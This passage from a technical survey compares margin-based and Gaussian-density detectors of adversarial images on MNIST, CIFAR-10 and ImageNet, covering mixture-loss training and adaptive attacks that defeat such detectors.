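| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 23.5 / 32.7 | 29.8 | 35.2 / 36.2 |
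| ResNet-18 | 8.6 / 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 / 13.9 |
| VGG-11 | 10.2 / 12.2 | 14.3 | 17.6 / 14.6 |

The combined score was best in every test, but most of the images sent to people were ones the classifier had already got right. For the ordinary ResNet-18 that was about seven in eight. (The paper's text mentions flagging nearly 77% of incorrect predictions, a figure that the table does not support.)

### Ratios of distances

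Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed an earlier and different trust score. They first drop the training points in the sparsest regions of each class. The score for a new input is its distance to the nearest remaining point of any other class, divided by its distance to the nearest remaining point of the predicted class. A high score means the predicted class is much closer than any other.

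This ratio can flag some inputs that the margin misses. Jiang and colleagues allow a variant that uses distances to the class means. For the mixture with means of 0 and 4, this variant gives a ratio of 1 at the boundary, 5 for a feature of 5, and only 1.25 for a feature of 20. Far from the data, all classes are about equally distant, so the ratio falls back towards 1 while the margin keeps growing.

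Jiang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a high enough ratio means the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible one for the data, and a low enough ratio means it disagrees. Agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, because even the best classifier makes mistakes where classes overlap.

On small and medium-sized tabular datasets, the score identified errors better than the model's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate, and it gave little or no improvement on images. The paper calls the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result".

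Distance also did worse than confidence in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which compared three signals for finding the errors of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The signals were softmax confidence, the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and the distance from a feature to the centre of its predicted class. That distance is closer to a simple density score than to a margin. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.923, distance had 0.822, and a logistic regression on all three signals had 0.881. The 5,000 predictions ranked most reliable included 8 errors when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the combination.

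Gogulapati also chose thresholds under risk control, accepting predictions only if a statistical upper bound on their error rate was below a target. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, one entropy threshold accepted 846 predictions, of which 15 (1.8%) were wrong. The upper bound was higher, at 4.0%, because it had to hold for 315 candidate rules at once, but it still met the 5% target. On the test set, the same threshold accepted 84.8% of images, compared with 80.6% for the three-signal combination. With only 250 calibration images, no rule that used distance could meet the target.

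Softmax confidence already tracks the margin closely, and in this experiment adding a crude measure of typicality made it worse at ranking ordinary mistakes, so a second signal can hurt. The experiment used one training run, one dataset and no attacks, and a stronger distance measure might have done better.

### Attacks that aim for high confidence

The main objection to margin detection is that attackers can choose how far past the boundary to go. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting for this, $\kappa$, the lead that the wrong class must reach. Consider again the mixture with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, where the logits differ by $4x - 8$. Suppose a defender sets each detector to flag 5% of clean features. The margin detector then flags features between about 1.57 and 2.43, and the density detector flags those below −1.64 or above 5.64. An attacker moves a feature from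 0 into class 1:

| $\kappa$ | Final feature | Margin | Density score | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −2.9 | Margin detector |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | −1.6 | Neither |
| 20 | 7 | 5 | −6.1 | Density detector |

An attacker can evade both detectors with any $\kappa$ between about 1.7 and 14.6, even without knowing that either exists. Running both also flags 10% of clean features, since each detector flags different ones.

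Li and colleagues provide the most direct comparison on real attacks, testing their margin-based detector against the Mahalanobis detector when attackers knew the classifier but not the defence. Their detector is a small network trained on attacked images to recognise high sensitivity from the input gradient. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 and on 20 classes of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, sensitivity | CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis | ImageNet, sensitivity | ImageNet, Mahalanobis |
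|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| FGSM | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Sensitivity was nearly perfect against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which minimise the $L_2$ size of the change. It was weakest against targeted PGD, which keeps raising the chosen class's score as long as its budget allows. Li and colleagues explain that $L_\infty$ attacks do not minimise the $L_2$ change and usually end far from the boundary. On MNIST the gap for targeted PGD was wider, with sensitivity scoring 0.72 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.90. FGSM is also an $L_\infty$ attack but takes only one step, which may be why sensitivity still detected it.

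The Mahalanobis detector therefore did better only against the attack that moved furthest past the boundary, and even then it was far from reliable on photographs. Margin is the better signal for attacks that stop early and for ambiguous clean inputs. Density is better for features that go past the wrong class and for unusual inputs that the classifier assigns to a class by a wide margin. An attack that places its features among ordinary members of the wrong class defeats both signals at that layer.

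Catching such an attack requires evidence other than closeness to the boundary. Li and colleagues added a second detector, a network that takes the raw pixels as input. It caught PGD and FGSM with an AUROC of 1.00 but did no better than guessing against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10. Using whichever detector was more certain gave an AUROC of at least 0.98 against every attack, although both detectors had been trained on examples of attacks.

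*MANDA* pairs its noise test with a check on whether an input still resembles its original class. Malicious traffic must remain malicious to be useful to the attacker, so it should stay near other malicious traffic even when the classifier labels it benign. Together the two tests caught 98.41% of Carlini-Wagner inputs at a 5% false positive rate, against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector.

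## The case for training the network so that its features form a mixture

Zheng and Hong, like Lee and colleagues, fitted Gaussians to the features of networks that had not been trained to make those features Gaussian. The fit can then be poor, and the mixture's boundary can differ from the classifier's. Some researchers therefore train the network to classify each input by the mixture's class probabilities, which makes the two boundaries the same. An extra penalty during training can also pull the features of clean inputs towards the Gaussians, which should make the density score more accurate.

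The shared boundary is certain, but the rest depends on how well the training works. Training on clean images also doesn't determine where altered images will fall in feature space.

*Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis* (Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer, 2015), an early relative of these methods, trains a network to produce features that vary little within a class and a lot between classes. The later methods also specify the Gaussians.

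### The Gaussian mixture loss

The network in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* has one Gaussian per class in place of the softmax layer, and it learns their means and covariances during training. With equal priors and identity covariances, and leaving out constants, the loss for a feature $h$ of class $y$ is

$$-\log \frac{e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y}}{e^{-(1+\alpha)d_y} + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-d_k}} + \lambda\, d_y, \qquad d_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

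In the earlier one-dimensional mixture, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, an image of class 1 could have a feature of 20.

- The classification term is the fraction with $\alpha = 0$. It only compares distances. The feature is 16 from its own mean and 20 from the other, so its loss is practically zero, although it is a very unusual value.
- The margin term, $\alpha$, makes the distance to the correct mean count for more. With $\alpha = 1$ the same feature has a loss of 56. To be closer to its own class under this stricter rule, a class 1 feature must lie between 2.34 and 13.66. The margin applies only in training, so the boundary for new inputs is still at 2.
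- The likelihood term, $\lambda d_y$, pulls every feature towards its class mean, even if the classification is already right. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it adds 12.8 to the loss at 20 and only 0.05 at 5.

The researchers kept $\lambda$ small so that the likelihood term matters mainly late in training, when the network already classifies most images correctly. They also reduced $\alpha$ from 1 on MNIST to 0.01 on ImageNet, because a wide margin is harder to achieve with many classes.

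They tested detection on MNIST using FGSM attacks with a step of 0.3, by attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. The new loss barely weakened the attack, since the network still misclassified 81.6% of the altered digits, compared with 84.9% for ordinary training. But the altered digits had much lower likelihoods than clean ones. At the threshold where the rates of missed attacks and false alarms are equal, both were 3.1%, versus 37.7% for an ordinary softmax network.

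That comparison unfairly favours the method, because the score for the softmax network was its largest logit rather than a density fitted to its features. Zheng and Hong's mixture, fitted after ordinary training, also separated altered digits from clean ones almost perfectly at this step size, although their attackers worked from a substitute network. The 2018 test included a fairer comparison with a softmax network that had an added penalty on the distance from each feature to its class centre. With that distance as the score, the error rate was 10.2%.

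Another attack raised the likelihood under a wrong class while changing the answer. It increased the equal error rate only to 4.3%, but it took a single step, so it was a weak test of what an informed attacker could do.

### Equal distances between the means

Wan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification*, changed the likelihood term. It now penalises the average squared distance from a feature to all $K$ class means:

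$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert h - \mu_k \rVert^2 = \lVert h - \bar\mu \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \mu_k - \bar\mu \rVert^2$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the class means. The right-hand side shows that this term draws all features and all means towards one central point, while the classification term pushes the classes apart. Wan and colleagues proved, using an approximation, that the loss is lowest when all the means are the same distance $d$ apart. Apart from a constant, it is then

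$$\log\left(1 + (K-1)e^{-d^2/2}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,d^2$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum is where the class means are about 2.7 apart. If each class had a variance of 1, about 9% of its features would be closer to the mean of any given other class than to their own, and the total across all nine other classes would be higher. Yet the networks misclassified only 5% to 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. The real clusters must therefore be tighter than the model assumes, unless the means end up further apart than the formula implies. Training with a mixture loss doesn't guarantee that the assumed density has the right scale.

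For detection, Wan and colleagues fitted a kernel density estimate to the trained features instead of using the mixture's own density. They also fitted one to the features of an ordinary softmax network. The table gives AUROC in percent against attackers who knew the classifier but not the defence. It includes reverse cross-entropy, a method from *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and Dong, 2017) that trains the network to spread its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes.

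| Attack | CIFAR-10, softmax | CIFAR-10, reverse cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, mixture loss | ImageNet, softmax | ImageNet, mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.2 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 74.9 | 98.4 |
| Basic iterative method | 60.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 | 72.6 | 92.6 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 85.4 | 93.9 | 98.9 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 76.5 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 85.6 | 99.5 |

This is the best evidence for changing the training, because the softmax and mixture columns use the same detector and differ only in the features. The evidence for Gaussian features in particular is weaker. Reverse cross-entropy, which is not designed to produce Gaussian features, came within 1.3 points of the mixture loss on three of the four attacks, so much of the gain may come from compact, well-separated features of any shape. Unlike the mixture loss, however, reverse cross-entropy had trouble converging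 on ImageNet.

Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence, using a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that counts as successful only if the altered image reaches the chosen class and its density is at least that of the median training image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 70.1% of the time against the network trained with the mixture loss, compared with 100% against the softmax network, and needed changes about six times as large. It lowered AUROC from 99.2 to 84.3 with the mixture loss, and from 76.5 to 53.8 with softmax.

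### Fixing the means in advance

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, fix the class means before training. They start from a mixture with identity covariance for every class. The boundary between two equally common classes then lies halfway between their means, so the margin at each mean is half the distance between them. An attacker will look for the closest pair of classes, so the aim is to maximize the smallest distance between means.

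Without some limit, moving the means outwards would increase the distances forever. Suppose no mean is longer than $r$. The squared distances between all pairs then satisfy

$$\sum_{i<j} \lVert \mu_i - \mu_j \rVert^2 = K\sum_i \lVert \mu_i \rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \sum_i \mu_i \Big\rVert^2 \le K^2 r^2$$

There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of means, so the average squared distance is at most $2Kr^2/(K-1)$. The smallest squared distance cannot exceed the average, and it reaches this limit only if all the distances are equal. The best arrangement is therefore an equilateral triangle for three classes, a regular tetrahedron for four, and so on. For ten classes and $r = 10$, as in the experiments, the means are 14.9 apart and the margin at each mean is 7.45.

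Pang and colleagues impose the symmetric arrangement from the start, and Papyan and colleagues later found that ordinary networks approach it after long training. But the loss Pang and colleagues use is only the classification term, so it has the weakness described above, that a feature far beyond its class mean can still have almost no loss.

The table gives the network's accuracy without a detector, in percent, on CIFAR-10 images altered by attackers who knew everything about the network. Pixel values span a range of 1, so a limit of 0.20 allows very visible changes.

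| Attack | Ordinary network, limit 0.04 | Fixed means, limit 0.04 | Ordinary network, limit 0.20 | Fixed means, limit 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.0 | 91.3 | 10.7 | 89.5 |
| Basic iterative method | 5.5 | 91.2 | 4.2 | 89.7 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 0.2 | 70.0 | 0.6 | 31.2 |

These results seem to overstate the network's robustness. An accuracy of almost 90% at a limit of 0.20 would mean that changes of up to 51 brightness levels out of 255 rarely fool the network. But the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled it nearly every time with an average change of 2.8 levels. That is an improvement on the ordinary network, which the attack fooled with about a quarter of that change (0.67 levels), but the other attacks missed many adversarial images.

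The large distances between the means probably explain why. At a class mean, the correct logit exceeds each of the others by half the squared distance, or 111. Each wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-48}$, which is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use. FGSM and the basic iterative method follow the gradient of the loss on the correct class, and here that gradient rounds to zero. The attack on the least likely class did much more damage because it follows the gradient for a wrong class, which doesn't vanish. The Carlini-Wagner attack works on the logits directly, so it avoids the problem.

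*Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) also fixes equally spaced means, but controls the shape of each cluster as well. For every batch of training images, its loss compares the mean and covariance of each class with those of a target Gaussian. The loss also includes the kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are and is 3 for a Gaussian. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, removing the kurtosis term lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 79.3%. As printed, the term keeps falling when the kurtosis drops below 3, so it favours light tails over exactly Gaussian ones. Light tails could still help a density detector, since fewer clean features would fall below its threshold, but Ali and colleagues designed their method to improve classification under attack, not as a detector.

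### An autoencoder that checks the image as well

All these methods judge an input by its features alone. Ghosh, Losalka and Black (2018), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks Using Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, add a check on the image itself. In their model an encoder $f$ turns an image into a short latent vector, and a decoder $g$ tries to rebuild the image from that vector. Each class has one Gaussian in the latent space. The training loss for an image $x$ of class $y$ is

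$$\lVert x - g(f(x) + \varepsilon) \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) - \mu_y \rVert^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a little random noise and $\alpha$ is here the weight on the distance to the class mean. The model assigns a new image to the class with the nearest mean. It rejects the image if the latent vector is too far from that mean or if the rebuilt image differs too much from the original.

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 2 so that the encoder maps it to the mean for 6. The latent distance is small, but the decoder outputs a 6, which looks nothing like the altered 2. To pass both checks, the attacker needs a latent vector that is close to the mean for 6 but decodes to a 2. Ghosh and colleagues argue that such vectors are very rare because the latent space has few dimensions and the training data densely cover the area around each mean.

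The tests used three image sets: MNIST, house numbers, and COIL-100, which has photographs of 100 objects. When the attacker knew only the encoder, the model accepted and misclassified at most 3.89% of MNIST images altered with FGSM, and it rejected all those altered with PGD. In a second test, the attacker also knew the decoder and both thresholds. For MNIST and the house numbers, the attacker tried to turn 100 images of each class into every other class, making 9,000 attempts per image set. The model rejected or correctly classified every altered image.

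A later test by Joe and colleagues contradicts this. They re-implemented the method and attacked it with a version of PGD that reduced the latent distance and the reconstruction error together. With thresholds that flagged 1% of clean images, the attack succeeded on 89% of MNIST digits at a perturbation limit of 0.3, and on 99% of CIFAR-10 images at a limit of 0.03. The re-implementation may have been weaker than the original, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was only 61%. Still, the MNIST result suggests that Ghosh and colleagues' attack, which also tried to keep the change small, was too weak to find the failures.

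The rejection rule was also poor at catching ordinary mistakes. The model rejected 2.6% of clean house-number images, and it would have classified about six in seven of those correctly. Ghosh and colleagues doubted that the design would scale to ImageNet, because autoencoders of this kind struggle to rebuild complex images.

### A separate cluster for adversarial features

Joe and colleagues found that clean and adversarial features overlap, which is a serious problem for this approach. The overlap appeared even in networks trained to group clean features into neat clusters, including Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoder. Joe and colleagues therefore include adversarial inputs in training.

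Their mixture has one fixed Gaussian for each class and an extra one at the origin for adversarial features. Training repeats these steps:

1. Attack the current network with PGD, moving each image's feature towards the nearest wrong class mean.
2. If the feature ends up close enough to that mean to pass the detector, label the altered image "adversarial".
3. If it does not, keep the image's original label.
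4. Update the network so that clean and altered images move towards the means for their labels.

At test time the detector does not use the extra Gaussian. It finds the nearest class mean and flags the input if the distance to that mean exceeds a threshold, so the adversarial cluster affects detection only by shaping the features during training.

Joe and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew exactly how it worked and ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 attacks that changed the answer and escaped detection, with thresholds that flag 1% of clean images. The third column shows results for the same training without the extra cluster, where every altered image keeps its original label. The fourth shows results for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with softmax confidence as the detection score.

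| Limit on the change | Extra cluster | No extra cluster | Adversarial training | Mahalanobis detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$, 0.03 (used in training) | 40 | 55 | 44 | 100 |
| $L_\infty$, 0.06 | 61 | 89 | 80 | 100 |
| $L_2$, 1.0 | 48 | 60 | 67 | 100 |
| $L_1$ (sum of all changes), 50 | 72 | 94 | 98 | 100 |
| $L_0$, 20 | 53 | 60 | 53 | 76 |

The extra cluster lowered the attacks' success rate in every row, and it helped most against changes larger than those in training. But the defence still depends on the attack used in training. Doubling the limit raised the success rate from 40% to 61%, and the $L_1$ attack succeeded 72% of the time. On MNIST, where training used a limit of 0.3, the success rate rose from 1% at that limit to 51% at 0.4.

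Other results are less favourable. Against an informed Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, with 2% false positives, the network with the extra cluster failed 57% of the time, compared with only 17% for the network without it. On CIFAR-10, at the limit used in training, its average AUROC was 0.69, while adversarial training reached 0.89. The advantage in the table therefore holds at a strict threshold but not for the ranking of inputs as a whole.

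### What the training costs

A defender has to retrain the classifier to use any of these methods, and this can change its accuracy on clean images. The reported figures for CIFAR-10, in percent, are:

| Method | Network | Ordinary training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture loss, Wan and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 93.6 | 95.0 |
| Fixed means, Pang and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 92.9 | 92.0 |
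| Fixed means and shape, Ali and colleagues | Shake-Shake-96 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
| Adversarial cluster, Joe and colleagues | Wide ResNet | 98 | 84 |

Shaping the features does little harm to accuracy and may improve it. Part of the gain that Wan and colleagues report may come from a different training schedule, because they took the figure for ordinary training from an older paper. On CIFAR-100, however, they trained both networks themselves, and the error rate fell from 21.6% to 20.8%.

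The large loss in the last row seems to come from training on attacks, since the version without the extra cluster reached only 87%, the same as adversarial training without any mixture. Training on attacks is also slow. Joe and colleagues ran a 20-step attack on the CIFAR-10 training images throughout 70 passes over the data.

The other methods need no examples of attacks. Ali and colleagues trained for 1,800 passes over the data, but found that 100 more were enough to adapt an already trained network, with slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 (97.1%). Even those 100 passes take far more computation than fitting a mixture afterwards, which needs one pass to collect the features and leaves the classifier unchanged.

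## The case that an informed attacker defeats the detector

Most of the detection rates reported so far were measured against attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector. An attacker who knows both can search for an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. Critics argue that such inputs usually exist and are easy to find, so a fitted density gives little security. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes how to test this. The attack should come after the defence is complete and use everything known about it, within agreed limits on what the attacker knows and may change. If the designers then repair the defence, they should test it again with a new attack aimed at the repaired version.

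### What the detector adds to the attacker's task

The detector computes its density score from features that the network computes from the input. The score therefore changes smoothly with the pixels almost everywhere, so an attacker can use the same tools to raise the score as to fool the classifier. The detector's value depends on how much more the attacker has to change the input to do both.

In the earlier mixture, with means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 1, a detector that accepts 95% of the clean features in each predicted class accepts class 1 features between 2.04 and 5.96. An attacker who starts at 0 has to reach 2 to change the answer and 2.04 to evade the detector as well, which is only 2% further. If the mean of class 1 were 10, the boundary would be at 5 and the accepted range would begin at 8.04, so the attacker would have to go 61% further. A density detector adds the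 most distance when the classes are compact and far apart. But that distance is in feature space, and the change in pixels may still be small.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) use a more general argument in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. If an altered input has the same features as an ordinary member of the wrong class, every score computed from those features will also be the same. This holds for a mixture with any number of components, a margin, or any combination of the two, so a more accurate density estimate would not help detect the input.

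They used this idea against a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether the logits stay stable. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. When the altered images had logits like those of clean images from another class, the detector caught 17% of them. An attack that also accounted for the noise reduced the detection rate to 0%, which is below the rate at which the detector flagged clean images. The same approach succeeded every time against a CIFAR-10 classifier that built a generative model on features from another network.

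Miller and colleagues had expected such attacks to be difficult. They argued that making a deep layer's activations match those of another image is a much stricter requirement than changing the network's answer, and they cited an earlier attack that could not do it reliably on MNIST or CIFAR-10. The 2020 results contradict this for the late layers of ordinary networks. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that matching is harder in adversarially trained networks, and it is probably harder in early layers too. However, the attacker only needs a match close enough to put the score on the clean side of the threshold.

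### Ten detectors, including a density detector

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know there was a detector, the second knew everything about it, and the third knew how it worked but not its trained parameters. Even against the first attacker, six of the ten did much worse than their designers believed. Against the second, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

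The table gives the average $L_2$ change that the fully informed attacker needed for some of these detectors.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density of last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Separate network that examines inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

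The kernel density detector is the most relevant here because it is a Gaussian mixture, with one small component on each training feature. On CIFAR-10 it failed even against attackers who ignored it, since most altered images had a higher density than the originals. On MNIST it increased the change an attacker had to make by 86%, which was by far the largest gain in the table and enough for people to begin noticing that something was wrong with the digits.

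Carlini and Wagner doubt that this detector's performance on MNIST would carry over to harder images. They compare it to a nearest-neighbour classifier, a type already known to resist attacks on MNIST. Another of their tests shows that MNIST results can be misleading. A detector based on principal components separated clean from altered digits very well, but only because the border pixels of clean digits are almost always exactly zero and the attack had changed them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10.

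Testing against weak attacks also made detectors look better than they were. The detector that examines inner layers caught 99% of images altered with FGSM or JSMA. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version the two researchers could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images, even though the attacker did not know about the detector.

### Tests by the detectors' own designers

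Zheng and Hong tested I-defender, their detector with one mixture per class, against an attack that takes the density into account. The attack searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong and that has a high enough likelihood under some wrong class, with a weight that sets how much the density counts. They built the attack on one CIFAR-10 network and tested the altered images on that network and on a separately trained network of the same design. The table gives their AUROC figures.

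| Attack (limit) | Attacked network, weight 0.001 | Attacked network, weight 1 | Separate network, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative $L_\infty$ (0.013) | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Iterative $L_\infty$ (0.0085) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Iterative $L_2$ (0.47) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| FGSM (0.075) | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

On the attacked network, giving the density more weight lowered AUROC to 0.60, not far above chance. The extra knowledge barely helped FGSM, probably because a single-step attack can't adjust after it fools the classifier. The iterative attacks took only ten steps, whereas Tramèr and colleagues often used a hundred or more, so an attack with more steps would probably push AUROC below 0.60. Joe and colleagues later ran informed attacks of up to 1,000 steps on the Mahalanobis detector, and most of them succeeded every time on CIFAR-10.

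ADA, which compares the mixture's class probabilities with the classifier's, did better in its designers' test. Miller and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector and its threshold. They set the threshold to flag 14% of clean images. At most about 25% of attempts changed the classifier's answer and escaped detection, at an average $L_2$ change of about 2.9. An uninformed Carlini-Wagner attack had escaped 19% of the time at a false positive rate of 12%. Miller and colleagues concluded that fooling both systems is "not so easy" even with full knowledge.

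The attack was weak, though. It went through the image one pixel at a time and kept any change that improved its objective. At an average change of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled even the classifier. Carlini and Wagner fooled an unprotected CIFAR-10 network with an average change of 0.169, about a fifteenth as much. The networks differed, but a gap that large suggests that many attempts failed because of the search method rather than ADA.

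Later designers tested against informed attackers more often, but their tests were not much more reliable. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no new defences had such a test in 2017, about a third had one in 2018, and nearly all had one by 2020. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which had already faced an adaptive attack, and found a stronger attack for every one. Most of the new attacks were simpler than the designers' own.

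### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Testing detectors one at a time cannot show that the next one will fail, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. It proves that anyone with a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ could use it to build a classifier robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

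Here a detector means a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a clean input $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label and, for every altered version within distance $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. Now suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $\hat{x}$. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it accepts, give its label as the answer.
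2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and give the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

The answer in step 1 is correct because $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. In step 2 the search always finds something, because the clean input $x$ is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$, but the triangle inequality limits how far away that can be:

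$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So the label of $x'$ is correct too, and step 3 never happens. The new classifier can fail only on inputs where the detector was not robust, and its accuracy on clean inputs is at least as high as the detector's.

For example, suppose inputs are single numbers, and a detector labels everything up to 3 as class A and everything from 7 upwards as class B, and rejects the rest. On a clean input of 3, it is robust at a distance of 3.8. An attacker limited to half that distance, 1.9, moves the input to 4.9, which the detector rejects. The classifier then searches from 3.0 to 6.8, finds that the detector accepts only 3, and correctly answers A. Tramèr points out that error-correcting codes work the same way, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

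The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that rejects any input for which the classifier's label changes somewhere within $\epsilon/2$. If an attacker moves a clean input by up to $\epsilon$, the point halfway between the two versions is within $\epsilon/2$ of both, and the classifier labels it correctly. If the altered input gets a wrong label, that label differs from the midpoint's, so the detector rejects the input. This is a margin detector in input space. It doubles the distance that the defence covers, but it rejects clean inputs that lie close to a boundary.

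### What the reduction implies for published claims

Tramèr used the result to check 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the accuracy with detection that its results implied, by subtracting the false positives, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary errors from 100%, unless the paper gave a suitable figure directly. He then compared this with the accuracy of the best available classifiers at half the distance. For 12 of the 14, the results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. The CIFAR-10 results include these:

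| Detector | Distance $\epsilon$ | Implied accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Mahalanobis | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Kernel density | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Logit stability under noise | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

ADA's 75% seems to come from its white-box test, in which at most 25% of attempts succeeded. Subtracting its 14% false positives and its classifier's 10.5% error rate would lower the figure to about 50%, which is still well above 30%. Because the attack searched pixel by pixel, it is much more likely that the attack was too weak than that a mixture fitted to an ordinary network had brought an unnoticed breakthrough in robust classification.

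The last row shows that passing this check proves little. The claim for the noise-based detector was modest enough to be plausible, but an informed attack reduced its detection rate to zero. Results for some detectors, including I-defender, were reported mainly as AUROC, which cannot be converted into a useful bound of this kind.

The reduction doesn't prove that any particular detector fails. The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so an efficient detector could exist even if no efficient classifier of equal strength does. Tramèr doubts that this explains the claims, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on training data than on computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on new ones.

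The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure for an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. The result concerns the worst possible attack within the limit, so a detector could still catch most attacks by people with less knowledge or skill.

### Keeping the network secret

Zheng and Hong answer the objection by pointing to a second, separately trained network in their test. The informed attack lowered AUROC to 0.60 on the network it targeted but left it at about 0.84 on the second. They explain that two networks can learn very different features from the same data, so an input that is typical under one network's mixture can be atypical under the other's. They consider protection against attackers who lack the parameters enough for most applications.

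On ImageNet the separate network's AUROC was even higher, at 0.97 against an iterative $L_\infty$ attack. But the attack only reduced that network's accuracy from 71.0% to 62.6%, so most of the altered images did not fool it. The images transferred badly between networks, and the attack was not designed to make them transfer well.

Carlini and Wagner tested secrecy with stronger attacks and found that it gave much less protection:

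- For the kernel density detector on MNIST, they gave the attacker the classifier but not the detector. The attacker fitted a separate density to 5% of the training data, which the defender had not used. The attack succeeded as often as before and with no larger changes.
- For the detector that adds an "adversarial" class, the attacker trained a complete copy of the defended network on different data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for an undefended network.
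- For the detector that examines inner layers, 84% of low-confidence adversarial inputs made against one copy also fooled another. Aiming for higher confidence raised this to 98%, at the cost of changes that were 28% larger.

Given these results, hiding only the detector gives little protection, because anyone with the classifier and some similar data can fit a density much like the defender's. Hiding the classifier as well makes attacks harder, since those in the second test needed changes more than twice as large as those made with full access. However, Miller and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers learned a close copy of a commercial classifier from perhaps ten thousand queries or more. A trained network is also not the kind of small, replaceable secret that Kerckhoffs' principle allows.

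### Detectors with guarantees

A proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed would answer the objection directly. Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, say their method "provides performance guarantee to norm constrained adversaries". They train one detector per class to accept clean images of that class and reject images of other classes, even after PGD has altered those other images to raise the detector's score. The detectors can check an ordinary classifier's answer or replace the classifier. When they replace it, the input is assigned to the class whose detector gives the highest score, or rejected if that score is too low.

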